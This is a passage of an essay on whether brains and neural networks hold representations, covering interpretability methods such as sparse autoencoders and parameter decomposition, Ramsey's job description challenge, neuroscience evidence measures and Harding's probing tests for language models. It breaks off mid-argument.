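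Information theory could justify calling the network's activity a representation here, but only in a weak sense. An object's shape can affect the agent's movements only through the network, so the network's activity over the whole fall must carry information about the shape. That activity is therefore a representation at the loosest of the three levels that Baker and colleagues distinguish. Some of the information is also in the agent's position, which depends on how the agent has responded so far. An analyst could measure when and where this information is present, but would still have to show that later neurons use some state *as* a measure of width, and Beer's maps suggest that none of them needs to.

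Each sensory neuron, however, responds more strongly the nearer the object is along its ray, and the interneurons use that response, much as Allen's lower machines used the sonar map. So one can accept Beer's conclusion about width and still hold that the network's sensory neurons represent distances.

Clark, in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, called Beer's analysis a "tour de force". He also saw it as an attempt to begin extending dynamical explanation to behaviours that seem well suited to the traditional kind. Whether it extends far enough is debatable, because the falling object stays in view and the task is hardly representation-hungry. Beer concedes some of this. He argues that an agent strictly needs only internal state to respond to what is no longer there, and that few people would call every internal state a representation. But he treats the question as empirical.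 If researchers reliably find meaningful states that stand in for an agent's goals or surroundings, he is content to call them representations. He examined only the best agent from 14 evolutionary runs, and left open how far the result would generalise.

### The loop counter

Beer could map his network's attractors because its surroundings consisted of one object's shape and position. Nobody can do that for a language model, and interpretability researchers have mostly looked instead for internal states with recognisable meanings. Their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. Many of these directions respond to something familiar, such as Arabic text or the Golden Gate Bridge.

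This success encouraged a view that its critics call the strong feature hypothesis. On this view, every variable in a network's computation is a direction in activation space, and people can understand the meaning of each direction on its own. If both claims are true, a long enough list of directions would describe the whole computation.

The critics, some of whom work on sparse autoencoders themselves, give the example of a counter inside a loop. Suppose part of a network repeats an operation five times and counts the repetitions. The counter has one simple job, but it corresponds to nothing in the network's input or output. A researcher who collected the texts on which it was high would find no common topic. To understand the counter, the researcher would have to know the procedure it belongs to.

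This is a good objection to the catalogue, but it doesn't remove representations from the explanation. Once we know the procedure, we would naturally say that the counter stands for the number of repetitions so far, and that it would be wrong if it skipped one. But the counter fails the stricter philosophical definition, which requires content about something outside the system. So either that definition is too narrow for computation, or explanations of computation depend on states that are not quite representations.

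Another objection is that a catalogue of features can keep growing without adding anything new. A network might encode coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape. A sparse autoencoder with spare capacity could instead learn nine directions, one for each combination, and so obscure the simpler scheme.

The critics also draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can have knowledge *tacitly*, in how it is disposed to behave, without any part encoding it. For example, a chess program may prefer a move because a search many moves deep gave that move a better score. The program stores the score but may have no state that represents why the move is better. Some knowledge has to be tacit, since a system that had to look up a rule for applying each of its rules would never act. Still, the search works on encoded positions, so the tacit knowledge in this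 example depends on explicit representations.

Other researchers have replied that the strong hypothesis is hard to test. A direction that makes no sense to anyone may not be a real unit of the computation, or it may be one that people can't understand, and researchers can't tell which with current methods. A clear counterexample would be a structure that plainly does some job in the computation but doesn't fit the model of single directions. Researchers have found features that need more than one dimension, but defenders of the hypothesis can accommodate these by loosening the definition of a feature. Defenders usually describe a transformer's small nonlinear networks, another possible counterexample, as approximately manipulating directions, and treat whatever doesn't fit this description as noise.

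The evidence supports fairly well the weaker claim that networks encode *many* variables as directions. Adjusting some directions reliably changes what a model does, but for many other concepts, steering a model this way has worked poorly. The loop counter example suggests starting from the procedure and working out the features afterwards, and in a neural network the procedure is in the weights.

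### Splitting the weights

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed attribution-based parameter decomposition, a method for splitting a network's weights into parts. Suppose a network has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights responsible may be scattered over many neurons and several layers. But if we write all the network's weights as one long list θ, the fact should correspond to one of several lists of the same length that add up to θ. Subtracting that list from θ should damage the network's answers about the sky and leave its other answers unchanged.

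The method searches for a set of such lists, or components, with three properties. They must be *faithful*, meaning that they add up to the original weights:

P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C = θ

The components must be *minimal*, so that only a few are needed for any one input. To enforce this, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, runs the network with only the top k, and penalises any difference from the original output. Finally, each component must be *simple*, meaning that it should involve few layers and its matrices should have low rank. A rank-one matrix responds to a single direction in its input and produces output along a single direction. Without the simplicity requirement, the whole network could count as one component.

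Braun and colleagues tried the method on toy networks whose correct parts they thought they knew. The smallest network compresses five inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs all five. Its weight matrix has one column for each input, and most inputs are zero at any given time. When only the third input is on, only the third column is needed to reconstruct it, so the five columns are the natural parts. The method found components that closely matched the columns in direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 (1 is a perfect match), but were about 11 per cent too short.

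In a harder test, a network had to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, so each neuron had to contribute to several. The method found one component for each function. When the team deleted half the components at random but kept the ones for the active inputs, the output usually changed little. A few components also contributed to the computation for a second input, and this became more common when the team spread the neurons over two layers.

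The method takes a lot of computation because each component is as large as the network. The user also has to guess k in advance. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) dealt with both problems. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces. For every input, it estimates each piece's causal importance g, from 0 to 1, and multiplies the piece by a random number between g and 1. A piece with g = 1 therefore stays unchanged, while one with g = 0 may shrink by any amount or vanish. Training lowers every g as far as possible while keeping the output the same. On the five-input network, the new method recovered the directions of the columns almost perfectly and their lengths to within 1 per cent.

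The two methods gave different results for the network with 100 functions. The earlier method divided the second weight matrix into 100 parts, roughly one for each function, while the later one found a single part that the network uses for every input. Bushnaq and colleagues think the earlier result was wrong and attribute it to a badly chosen k. That result had looked convincing because each part had a sensible description of what it did, so such a description is weak evidence that a part is real.

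These methods still yield features. Braun and colleagues describe each part of the five-input network as reading from one direction and projecting to another, and they point out that the parts they find in the weights imply a set of directions in activation space. A researcher who started from activations would call the directions for the five inputs features. Here the parts are found first and the features follow from them, which is the order the loop-counter argument recommends.

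### A small language model, taken apart

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a third version of the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It was the largest model anyone had decomposed more or less whole at that point, although they left out the matrices that turn words into vectors and back. Previous work had decomposed one layer of GPT-2 small.

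The new version searches for the most damaging combination of supposedly unimportant components to remove, whereas the previous one removed them at random. This is meant to rule out fake explanations, such as a decomposition with a separate component for every training text, each reproducing the right output for its own text and marked as unimportant for all the others. Such a decomposition would be a lookup table and wouldn't explain how the network works. It would fail the test because, if these components really were part of the network, switching some of them on for the wrong text would ruin the output.

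The team found about 10,000 pieces in use, of which the model needs around 205 on average at each position in a text. Giving the method room for eight times as many pieces hardly changed the number in use, whereas two activation-based methods filled most of their extra room. This is encouraging, given the worry that the list of pieces could grow endlessly.

The decomposed model only partly matches the original. When pieces that the method marks as unimportant are removed at random, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 27 per cent of its training. Searching for the most harmful removals does far more damage. After a short search, the outputs still somewhat resemble the original's, but after a longer one they have no useful relation to them. Some of the pieces marked as unimportant must therefore matter in combination. Bushnaq and colleagues accept this, and argue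 that complete robustness to such removals might be too strict a requirement.

In one case study, the model is given the text "The princess lost" and assigns the word "her" a probability of 0.586. A simple search finds six pieces that predict "her" more confidently than the full model. These six don't adequately explain the prediction, because the worst removals of other pieces lower the probability to less than 0.0005. A search that allows for such removals keeps 150 pieces, and the team doesn't claim to understand them all.

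They describe the main pathway in openly representational terms, writing that it carries a "femaleness" attribute from "princess" to the next word. They have some causal evidence for this, since removing one piece at the end of the pathway makes "his" the most likely word. But an earlier piece in the same pathway responds to women's names and also to a range of unrelated contexts, perhaps scientific ones in particular. "Femaleness" describes what the pathway contributes to this sentence better than it describes everything each piece does.

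The team also edited the model by hand. They chose a piece that responds to the first character of an emoticon and changed the direction it writes, so that the model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. They knew which weights to change because they had described the piece as an emoticon detector. A conventional patch trained on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects, and the team admits that it picked a favourable case.

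Bushnaq and colleagues describe two parts of the model's attention module. One responds to forms of "to be" and the other to the word "it", and together they make the model attend from "is" back to "it". The team calls the pair a detector for phrases like "it is", but an "overzealous" one, because it often connects "is" to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

The weights alone don't make this a mistake. The pieces multiply the same numbers in the same way in both cases, and they would be working perfectly if we described them as linking "is" to any earlier "it". Calling the pair overzealous assumes that its job is to find a certain kind of phrase. The team suggests that training might have given it that job because different kinds of text tend to follow "there is" and the various uses of "it is", so detecting these constructions helps the model predict what comes next. Beer also judged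 his agent by its task, but he applied that standard to where the agent ended up, while the researchers here apply it to one small part of the network.

A critic of representations could instead say that the pair improves the model's predictions when the two words belong together and may not when they don't. This description includes a purpose and a standard of success without treating anything as a representation.

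## The charge that a representation is only a causal go-between renamed

The philosopher William Ramsey turned this kind of redescription into a general challenge, which he called the job description challenge, in his book *Representation Reconsidered* (2007). He thought philosophers had put too much effort into explaining what gives a representation its particular content and too little into explaining what makes a state work as a representation. Ward (2026) sets out Ramsey's demand in detail in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*. Anyone who calls a state a representation must explain, in causal or computational terms, how the system uses that state, and show that what the state stands for matters to that use.

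An internal state can have content and still be only a causal go-between. A dictionary that props open a door has content, but only its weight keeps the door open. A traveller who looks up a word in the same dictionary is using it as a representation.

Ward finds two constraints on the job description in Ramsey's discussion. It has to at least roughly fit the things people already call representations, such as maps, books, hand signals and the positions of compass needles. It also can't be so strict that it excludes states scientists usefully treat as representations, or so loose that nearly everything qualifies, which was Ramsey's main worry.

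### Receptors and refrigerator lights

One of the notions he thought too loose was the *receptor*, a state that some condition in the world reliably activates. Neuroscientists often say that such a state represents that condition.

A refrigerator has a receptor in this sense. When the door opens, a spring pushes out a small switch and the lamp comes on. The switch's position almost always matches the door's, and the lamp depends on it. Someone who knew only that the opening door releases the switch, and that the switch then closes the circuit, would understand why the lamp comes on. One could also say that the switch represents the door as open, but standing for the door has nothing to do with how the switch turns on the lamp.

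Ramsey made the same point about the immune system, which reacts consistently to infections without having the job of representing them. He concluded that receptors are only "causal mediators" or "relay switches". If being a receptor were enough to count as a representation, the claim that thinking involves representations would mean only that specific conditions trigger some of the states involved in thinking. Ramsey called this a "remarkably boring thesis".

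The compass needle is a difficult case for Ramsey because he counts it as an everyday representation, even though it responds to a magnetic field as reliably as any receptor responds to its stimulus. It differs from a receptor because a hiker reads it. Most everyday representations have such a reader, and Ramsey's challenge is to explain how a brain state could represent something without one.

Ramsey thought some states could pass his test. Tonneau (2011), reviewing the book in *Metaphor and Truth*, reports that only the structured representations of the computational theory of mind do. A system that runs a model has parts that stand in for things in the world, and it works something out about those things by operating on the parts. Toto seems to qualify, because its landmark network gives the right directions as a result of its links matching the real corridors. DroNet's collision number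 looks more like the refrigerator switch, because a nearer obstacle raises the number and a higher number lowers the drone's speed.

Several philosophers think Ramsey dismissed receptors too quickly. Rupert (2018), in *Representation and Mental Representation*, argues that a scientific notion of representation doesn't have to match the everyday one, and that detectors are representations when they belong to a cognitive system. This would distinguish a neuron from the switch that turns on a refrigerator's lamp. But the difference then lies in the surrounding system, and one would still have to explain what that system does with the detector's state that the lamp doesn't.

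*Evaluating Neural Representations* (2024) offers another defence. Many causes lie between a face and the activity of a neuron in the brain's face area, including light, the retina and several stages of processing. The paper holds that calling the activity a representation of a face gives neuroscientists a convenient way to justify focusing on the face and skipping the rest. It compares this with the biologist Ernst Mayr's distinction between proximate and ultimate causes. This is a good point about why the word is useful, but it doesn't show that the activity works as a representation, because we also explain the refrigerator lamp by mentioning the door and skipping the spring.

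### Four measures of a neural response

Neuroscientists have usually argued about particular brain areas rather than about what job a state must do to count as a representation. In *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) tried to state precisely what evidence neuroscientists look for. To show that a neural response represents a feature, researchers try to establish that the response is sensitive to that feature, specific to it, invariant to other features, and functional, meaning that later processes use it.

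Their running example is a person who looks at an apple and decides whether to eat it. Let s be the apple's ripeness, r a neural response that may represent ripeness, and n some other feature, such as colour. Three of the four properties have formulas:

sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

invariance = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s)

H is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. I is mutual information, or how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The vertical bar means "given", so H(r | s) is the uncertainty about the neural response that remains once we know how ripe the apple is. All three measures run from 0 to 1.

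Suppose half the apples are ripe, so that H(s) is 1 bit, and half are red, whether ripe or not. A neuron has four equally likely firing rates, so H(r) is 2 bits. Unripe apples produce one of the two lower rates and ripe apples one of the two higher ones. Ripeness can therefore be determined from the firing rate, so I(s; r) is 1 bit and sensitivity is 1. Specificity is 0.5, because ripeness accounts for 1 of the 2 bits in the firing rate. Invariance to colour is 0 if colour determines which of the two possible rates occurs, and 1 if random noise does.

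The visual system shows why researchers need more than sensitivity. With a sophisticated decoder, they can recover an object's category from early visual areas. Later areas can't be more sensitive than early ones to anything in the image, because processing never adds information about the input. But activity in the inferotemporal cortex is more specific to category, meaning that more of its variation follows the category. Some responses there are also invariant to the object's orientation, meaning that they stay the same when the object turns.

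A response can also seem to track one feature when it really tracks another. If all the ripe apples in an experiment are red and all the unripe ones green, a neuron that responds to colour will look like a ripeness neuron. The remedy is to measure sensitivity again with colour held fixed:

conditional sensitivity = I(s; r | n) / H(s | n)

If some green apples are ripe and the neuron responds to all green apples alike, this value is zero among the green ones. Researchers who study number perception similarly test whether a response still depends on the number of dots in a cloud when the dots' density or total area stays the same.

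Sensitivity also depends on how finely the researcher divides up the feature. If there are eight equally common degrees of ripeness, a neuron that indicates only whether an apple is in the riper half provides 1 of the 3 bits needed to identify the degree. Its sensitivity to the degree of ripeness is a third, but the same neuron's sensitivity to "ripe enough to eat" is 1.

Functionality has no formula of its own because it depends on causal use, which statistics alone can't establish. For example, activity may spill over from a ripeness area into a neighbouring one that plays no part in the decision. The neighbouring activity would then carry information about both the apple and the choice. Direct intervention provides better evidence. When Salzman and colleagues stimulated neurons in the motion area MT that preferred a particular direction of movement, monkeys more often reported seeing movement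 in that direction. Damage to MT in monkeys, and magnetic suppression of the corresponding area in humans, specifically impaired the perception of motion.

*Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, by Pohl, Walker and colleagues, is a revised version published in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience* in 2026. The formulas for sensitivity, specificity and invariance are the same, but the team now calls the four properties "conceptual dimensions" instead of "desiderata", a word that implies good evidence should have them. They add that no region of the space these dimensions define corresponds to stronger evidence than any other. The apple example now includes the apple's age and packaging as further features to rule out, and the neighbouring area and its spillover as a rival to the response that the person really uses. The worked cases now cover orientation, number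 and location but not faces, although the introduction still uses the face area as an example. Pohl and colleagues still hope to help determine when evidence for a representation is strong, so they have only partly given up the original aim.

### The same predictions from a causal mediator

The refrigerator switch does very well by these standards. Suppose the door is open half the time and the switch is in the wrong position one time in a hundred, at random. Its sensitivity and specificity to the door are then both about 0.92, and its invariance to the food inside is 1. It is also functional, because pressing it by hand while the door is open turns off the lamp. If the switch is only a causal mediator, high scores alone can't show that a neuron is anything more.

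Pohl and colleagues can fairly reply that they set out to organise the evidence neuroscientists already use, not to define representation. Their measures help identify which feature and which response matter, and are good at distinguishing a response to ripeness from one to colour, or an area that affects the choice from one that receives spillover. But Ramsey's challenge is the prior one of showing that such a response is a representation and not just a causal go-between, and the 2026 revision does not answer it.

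Ramsey and the neuroscientist John Krakauer replied to the 2024 version in *Mental Representation Without Neural Representation*. They accept that there are cognitive representations at higher levels of analysis, but find no compelling evidence that neurons represent anything. According to Sprevak and Fallon, who edited the special issue of *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* that contains the reply, Krakauer and Ramsey argue that Pohl and colleagues overstate what researchers gain by positing neural representations, because positing causal mediators brings equivalent benefits. They conclude that the standard of evidence should be higher and should depend on, for example, how higher-level computational operations "consume" the state.

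The experiments on MT are a good test of the argument, since few claims about neural representation have better support. A causal account can predict their results without assuming that the neural activity stands for motion. On this account, rightward movement excites certain neurons, and their activity makes the monkey more likely to report rightward movement. Stimulating these neurons should therefore produce more such reports, and destroying them should impair the task. The account also covers an experiment by Bradley and colleagues, in which an ambiguous picture of a rotating cylinder seemed to change direction while the picture itself stayed the same. Activity in MT predicted which direction the viewer reported. This would be surprising if the neurons merely copied the image, but not if they are a step on the way to the report.

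So Krakauer and Ramsey are right about prediction, at least here. But if their argument rested on prediction alone, it would rule out too much. A description of each step of Toto's route-finding as one group of machines exciting another would predict every turn the robot makes. If an equally predictive causal account were enough to disqualify a representation, Toto's map would be disqualified along with the refrigerator switch, and so would the higher-level representations that Krakauer and Ramsey themselves accept. Their argument therefore has to rest mainly on consumption.

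Allen, Brooks's first robot, gives some idea of what the higher standard might require. Its *pathplan* machine corrects the heading with the estimate from *integrate*, which makes sense only if the number records a distance. If it recorded the robot's temperature instead, *pathplan* could carry out the same steps, but the result would be useless. The lamp's dependence on the switch is different, because closing a circuit lights a lamp whatever the switch's position indicates. A sceptic could reply that the two machines are still just causes and effects. That is true, but Ramsey asked for a causal account in which the content matters to the use, so an account of this kind meets his demand.

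Krakauer sets a much higher bar than this. He holds that representations are what people use when they deliberate openly and understand things, as when they contemplate black holes or imagine Narnia. In his view, most intelligent behaviour needs none; an arctic fox, for example, survives without wondering what ice is. He also rejects the idea that cognitive maps and internal models in animals are a first step towards human thought. By that standard, even a clear case of consumption in Allen or a rat would count for little, though it might meet the standard Ramsey set in 2007. The disagreement is therefore partly about what the word "representation" should refer to.

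### States that nobody has observed

In the same special issue, Kenneth Aizawa objects that Pohl and colleagues overlook a different source of evidence. His *Evidence for Representation* describes how scientists posit states they can't observe to explain what they do observe, which he calls abduction. His main example is Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's Nobel Prize-winning work on the nerve impulse, which he thinks relied on abduction. Psychologists have reasoned similarly. In 1948 Edward Tolman proposed that rats have cognitive maps, to explain how they found their way through mazes. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky recorded from cells in the hippocampus, later called place cells, that they took to represent a rat's position and orientation.

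This is an effective reply to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who was suspicious of any explanation that appealed to inner events nobody could observe independently. But Krakauer and Ramsey can accept unobserved states. They doubt that such a state should count as a representation when a causal mediator would explain the same behaviour. Aizawa's account of abduction can't settle this, because he explicitly separates abduction from any theory of how to choose between rival explanations, and Krakauer and Ramsey are asking for such a choice.

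Aizawa's example from Tolman is more convincing than his general argument. In it, a rat has learned two winding routes to food and, when both are blocked, heads straight for the food along a path it has never used. We would expect this if the rat had stored the layout of the maze, but not if it relied on a chain of receptors, each triggering the next turn. Ramsey accepts stored layouts of this kind as representations. The behaviour is then evidence for a mediator whose parts correspond to places and whose use depends on that correspondence. Aizawa admits that nobody yet has a theory of how results like Tolman's combine with recordings from single cells. He also leaves open whether such recordings are observations of representations or data from which researchers infer them. Drayson (2025) defends the view stated in her title, *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*.

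Daniel Burnston and Tomás Ryan think the debate went wrong when researchers assumed that single neurons encode information in their spikes and that neural representation starts there. Sprevak and Fallon report that the pair suggest a claim about neural representation is really a commitment to "latent structures", which govern how the whole organism responds. These structures could take many physical forms, so whether an isolated neuron responds to an edge or a face may matter little. In *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, Burnston had already criticised a related assumption he calls "algorithmic homuncularism", the view that distinct parts of the brain carry distinct contents and that the causal links between them carry out the steps of an algorithm.

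If Burnston and Ryan are right, much of the evidence that Krakauer and Ramsey criticise was never essential, and a neuron that is only a relay switch is no threat to representation. But a structure can govern behaviour without standing for anything. The attractors in Beer's circle-catching agent govern how it responds to every falling object, yet Beer found no sign that any of them represents width. To meet the job description challenge, Burnston and Ryan would have to add that a latent structure corresponds to something and that the organism relies on the correspondence. They have identified a better place to look for representations, but have not shown what would count as finding one.

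It also makes the vehicle harder to identify. Mace points out that philosophers have said much more about the role that makes something a neural representation than about the structures or processes that are supposed to play it. A researcher who can't say where a latent structure begins and ends will struggle to intervene on it alone.

### One state, many behaviours

Ward, whose paper appears in the same issue, addresses Ramsey's challenge more directly. She starts from the idea, which others developed for perception, that a representation must be *decouplable* from the stimulus. The philosopher Tyler Burge, for example, distinguishes merely registering what reaches the senses from perceiving an object as the same size while it moves closer and its retinal image grows.

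This gives some grounds for treating the refrigerator switch and DroNet differently. The switch responds only to pressure on its tip, so a milk carton leaning on it will turn off the lamp even when the door is open. DroNet's collision number groups together obstacles that look quite different, so it has some of the constancy Burge describes. However, Burge does not offer constancy as an independent criterion of representation, and Ward takes no position on receptors.

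Ward herself focuses on *directive* states, which shape what a system does instead of carrying information about the world. Everyday examples of directive representations include blueprints and the footprints painted on the floor of an airport body scanner. The counterpart of a receptor is a *trigger*, a state that reliably brings about a specific behaviour. The heart's contractions distribute oxygen, but it would be strange to say that they command the blood to do so. Ward thinks that a motor neuron in the spinal cord likewise causes a muscle to contract without commanding it to.

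She proposes that a directive state is a representation if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome and can bring that outcome about through different behaviours. A contribution is specific, roughly, if small changes to the state produce small changes in the outcome. This excludes the activity in the cerebellum that keeps a person balanced while throwing a ball, because balance contributes to almost any action. The requirement of different behaviours separates representations from triggers. If activity in the premotor cortex leads a monkey to grasp an object, using whichever fingers and arm movements suit the object's shape and the hand's starting position, that activity represents grasping. It would represent grasping even if the monkey had always grasped in the same way, provided that the monkey would adjust if it lost a finger or met an obstacle.

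This reply to Ramsey answers the charge most clearly, because some states fail the test and an experimenter can find out which. If the experimenter blocks the usual movement, a representation of the outcome should lead to another movement that achieves it, whereas a trigger should not. In Ward's view, Watt's governor fails because its arms can move the valve only through the linkage. DroNet's collision number fails as a command to slow down because it affects the speed only through the formula. In Toto, by contrast, exciting the group for a particular landmark sends the robot there by different movements depending on where it starts.

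Krakauer and Ramsey could still give a causal account of each movement the monkey makes, and Ward doesn't deny this. She argues that mentioning the outcome explains why such different movements all end in a grasp, which a list of the separate causes would not. The test may be rather easy to pass, though. The dial of a thermostat that controls both a heater and an air conditioner passes it, since each setting produces its own room temperature, whether that takes heating or cooling.

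Ward recognises a related difficulty, using an example Ramsey suggested. The heart can circulate blood at 80 beats a minute or at 90. If these are different behaviours, the heart is decouplable from both and starts to look like a representation. One solution is to count only the differences that matter for the purpose of the explanation, but then the same state could be a representation in one study and not in another. The other solution, also suggested by Ramsey, is to count two behaviours as different only if the system that consumes the state treats them differently. Ward warns that this could become circular, because the consumer's steady response might be used both to classify the behaviours and to show that the state is independent of them.

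Under her account, many of the motor commands and goals that neuroscientists describe would also no longer count as representations. She regards this as a strength, because neuroscientists use the word so loosely, and compares it with Ramsey's equally radical denial that receptors are representations.

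## The case that representations explain success and error

Ward's account covers states that direct behaviour, but realists about representation more often start with states that should match the world. They argue that a match explains why a system succeeds, and that a mismatch explains why and how it fails. Allen's *integrate* machine is a simple example. Suppose the robot heads for a spot 5 metres away and travels 2 metres, but its wheels slip and *integrate* records 3. The robot will then stop about a metre short, as it would if a faulty wheel sensor had caused the same error. The size and direction of the error in the estimate predict the size and direction of the miss, whatever caused the error.

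A purely causal account could also predict where the robot stops, but explaining why it stops *short* requires comparing the number in *integrate* with the distance on the floor, and therefore treating the number as a record of distance.

### Task, relation and algorithm

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), the philosopher Nicholas Shea developed this idea into a general account with three parts: a job the system does, internal states with useful relations to the things the job involves, and processing that suits those relations.

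Shea calls the job a *task function*, an outcome that the system produces robustly in varied conditions and that some process, such as natural selection, deliberate design or learning, has stabilised. Burnston reports that Shea allows even very recent learning to count. Task functions make failure possible. A stone that stops halfway down a hill hasn't failed at anything, because nothing selected it for reaching the bottom.

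The useful relations, which Shea calls *exploitable relations*, include correlation and structural correspondence. DroNet's collision number p correlates with the nearness of obstacles, and the links in Toto's network correspond to the routes between landmarks. Since any state correlates with many things, Shea counts only relations that help explain, without going through some other relation, how the system performs its task function. DroNet's number also correlates with likeness to the training frames labelled 1, but that likeness helps the drone avoid collisions only because those frames showed near obstacles, so nearness is the better candidate for what the number represents. The account might not settle whether the number represents nearness or the probability of a collision, since both would explain the drone's success. Shea accepts some indeterminacy when either content explains the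 behaviour equally well.

The third part is an algorithm. Many processes could produce the same behaviour, and Shea thinks a realist must find out which one the system uses. The system's internal states have to interact as the algorithm requires, usually with different contents at different stages. Toto's states do this when it adds up distances along the links and then picks a direction. DroNet's speed formula has hardly any stages, so its use of p is a much weaker example.

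### Three tests for a language model

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns conditions for representation that philosophers widely accept into tests for language models, using Shea's account as the main example. Harding divides a model at some layer. The earlier part turns a sentence into an activation, and the later part turns the activation into an output. A *goodness measure* scores the output for a particular task. The activations across all the task's sentences represent a property, such as a word's part of speech, if they meet three criteria.

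- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property. To test this, a researcher trains a probe to predict the property from the activations and checks it on new sentences.
- **Use:** the model uses this information for the task. The researcher alters an activation so that probes become less certain about the property, while leaving other information unchanged. The output should get worse.
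- **Misrepresentation:** an activation can be wrong about the property. The researcher alters it so that the probes' predictions move towards the truth. If the output improves, the original activation misrepresented the property.

A successful probe sets a minimum on the information in the activations:

information about the property ≥ H(property) − the probe's average loss

If half the words are nouns and half are verbs, the entropy H of the labels is 1 bit. A probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits then shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about whether a word is a noun or a verb.

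Harding illustrates misrepresentation with a hypothetical error by BERT, a language model that researchers tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Suppose BERT rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suspects that it has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb. Say the probes give "verb" a probability of 0.9. The researcher changes the activation until the probes give "noun" a probability of 0.9, and checks that probes for other properties still make the same predictions. If the suspicion is right, BERT should now be more likely to accept the sentence. If its judgement stays the same, an error in this activation didn't cause the rejection, even though the probes gave "verb" a high probability.

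A causal account could record that this shift towards "noun" makes BERT more likely to accept the sentence. But when BERT takes a verb for a noun, the helpful shift should be towards "verb". Both shifts bring the activation closer to the truth about the word. If such corrections reliably help, the realist can explain both cases in the same way. If a shift towards "noun" helped with every grammatical sentence, whatever the word was, the activation would be working more like a general control on how readily BERT accepts sentences.

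By Harding's definition, a model uses information on a given sentence if removing it makes the output worse. This gives an odd result when the activation wrongly indicates a verb. Removing that information would probably lower BERT's confidence that the sentence is ungrammatical and so improve the output, which would mean that BERT wasn't using the information that led to its error. A researcher could avoid this by testing for use on sentences where the activation is right, or by counting any systematic change in the output as use.

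Another difficulty is that one activation can carry information about several properties. Suppose BERT has to choose between "wave" and "waves" in a sentence that begins "The man with the children". A researcher removes information about which nouns are singular, and BERT loses its preference for "waves". This could be because BERT uses the number of the nouns, or because the removal also disrupted its analysis of which noun goes with the verb. Harding therefore requires probes for every other property to give nearly the same predictions after the removal as before. No experiment can check every property, or every way the later layers might read the activation, so she proposes training several probes as a sample. Whether an activation represents something then becomes a matter of degree, which she regards as a virtue.

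Not everyone thinks Harding's third criterion is necessary, though information alone can't always account for error. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it *is* so, which rules out misrepresentation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) nevertheless calls the criterion redundant for its purposes, and its evidence that a model uses a belief already includes behaviour that degrades as the belief becomes less accurate. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves the criterion out because representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own. That is true, since a wrong activation leads to a wrong output only if later layers use it in a certain way, but Harding's test allows for this by requiring that correcting the activation change the output.

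### Who decides that a state is wrong

An opponent can deny that there was an error by describing the activation more exactly. Suppose the "verb" activation occurs for verbs and also for plural nouns that look like verbs and follow a word such as "danced". If it represents that whole class, its occurrence for "waltzes" is not an error. This description also fits the recorded activations better than "verb" does. Interpretability researchers might well encounter this form of Fodor's disjunction problem.

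A more exact description can always fit that record at least as well, but the sentence is still grammatical and BERT still rejects it. If the activation is right, the error must be in the later layers, which treat everything in the class as a verb. Harding's test can't determine which is at fault, because changing the later layers might also repair the output. A realist could blame the activation on the grounds that those layers handle it correctly in nearly all other sentences, but this already assumes a standard for what the network should be doing.

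For Shea, the standard can come from a network's training history. An advantage is that it then doesn't depend on what anyone now wants from the network. However, Harding raises the problem that BERT has gone through two kinds of training with different goals. A tendency to treat ambiguous words as verbs might help it fill in missing words but make it worse at judging grammar. Harding also leaves open whether picking up a task from examples in a prompt counts as the kind of learning that can set a standard.

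Training can also build in mistakes. If the people who labelled DroNet's images had marked every hedge as clear, the network would have learned to give a low collision number in front of a hedge. That number would be correct by the standard of its training, but it would fail the designers' purpose because the drone would hit the hedge.

Harding lets the researcher choose the task whose performance needs explaining, even if nobody trained the model for it. *Representation in large language models* accepts this for particular applications but holds that a general account should avoid it. Otherwise, the same activation could be wrong for one user and right for another. For example, if someone used BERT to find sentences that hasty readers will stumble over, rejecting the sentence about waltzes could be a success.

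Another possible standard is later correction, on which an activation is wrong if further training on the task would remove it. This covers mistakes that past training never penalised, but it makes the content of a present state depend on what someone does to the network later. If the standard counts only training that actually happens, a network whose weights never change again would never misrepresent anything.

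Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, sets a stricter condition for the kind of representation that theories of mind usually try to explain. The system's own organisation must register the failure, so an outside observer's judgement isn't enough. Nothing in the example suggests that BERT's mistake about "waltzes" meets this condition. Wu allows that weaker notions of representation may be legitimate elsewhere.

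Once a researcher has fixed the task, it is a matter of fact whether correcting an activation improves the output. It is harder to show that facts about the network determine which task to choose. A realist who uses training history to determine the task must either accept that the drone in front of the hedge represents its surroundings correctly or explain why the designers' purpose overrides the training.

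### Learning from mistakes

Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, try to ground the standard in the agent's own goals. They call an agent instrumentally rational if it chooses means that suit its goals. In their example, a student named Alice waits at a bus stop for the 9:05 to the university, unaware that the service ended the day before. If we can't attribute a false belief to her, they argue, we may have to call her irrational. Their argument has five steps:

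1. The agent is instrumentally rational.
2. If a rational agent represents its situation adequately, it chooses means that are likely to achieve its goals.
3. In some cases, the agent chooses means that are unlikely to achieve them.
4. In those cases, it either isn't rational or doesn't represent its situation adequately.
5. Since it is rational, it doesn't represent its situation adequately.

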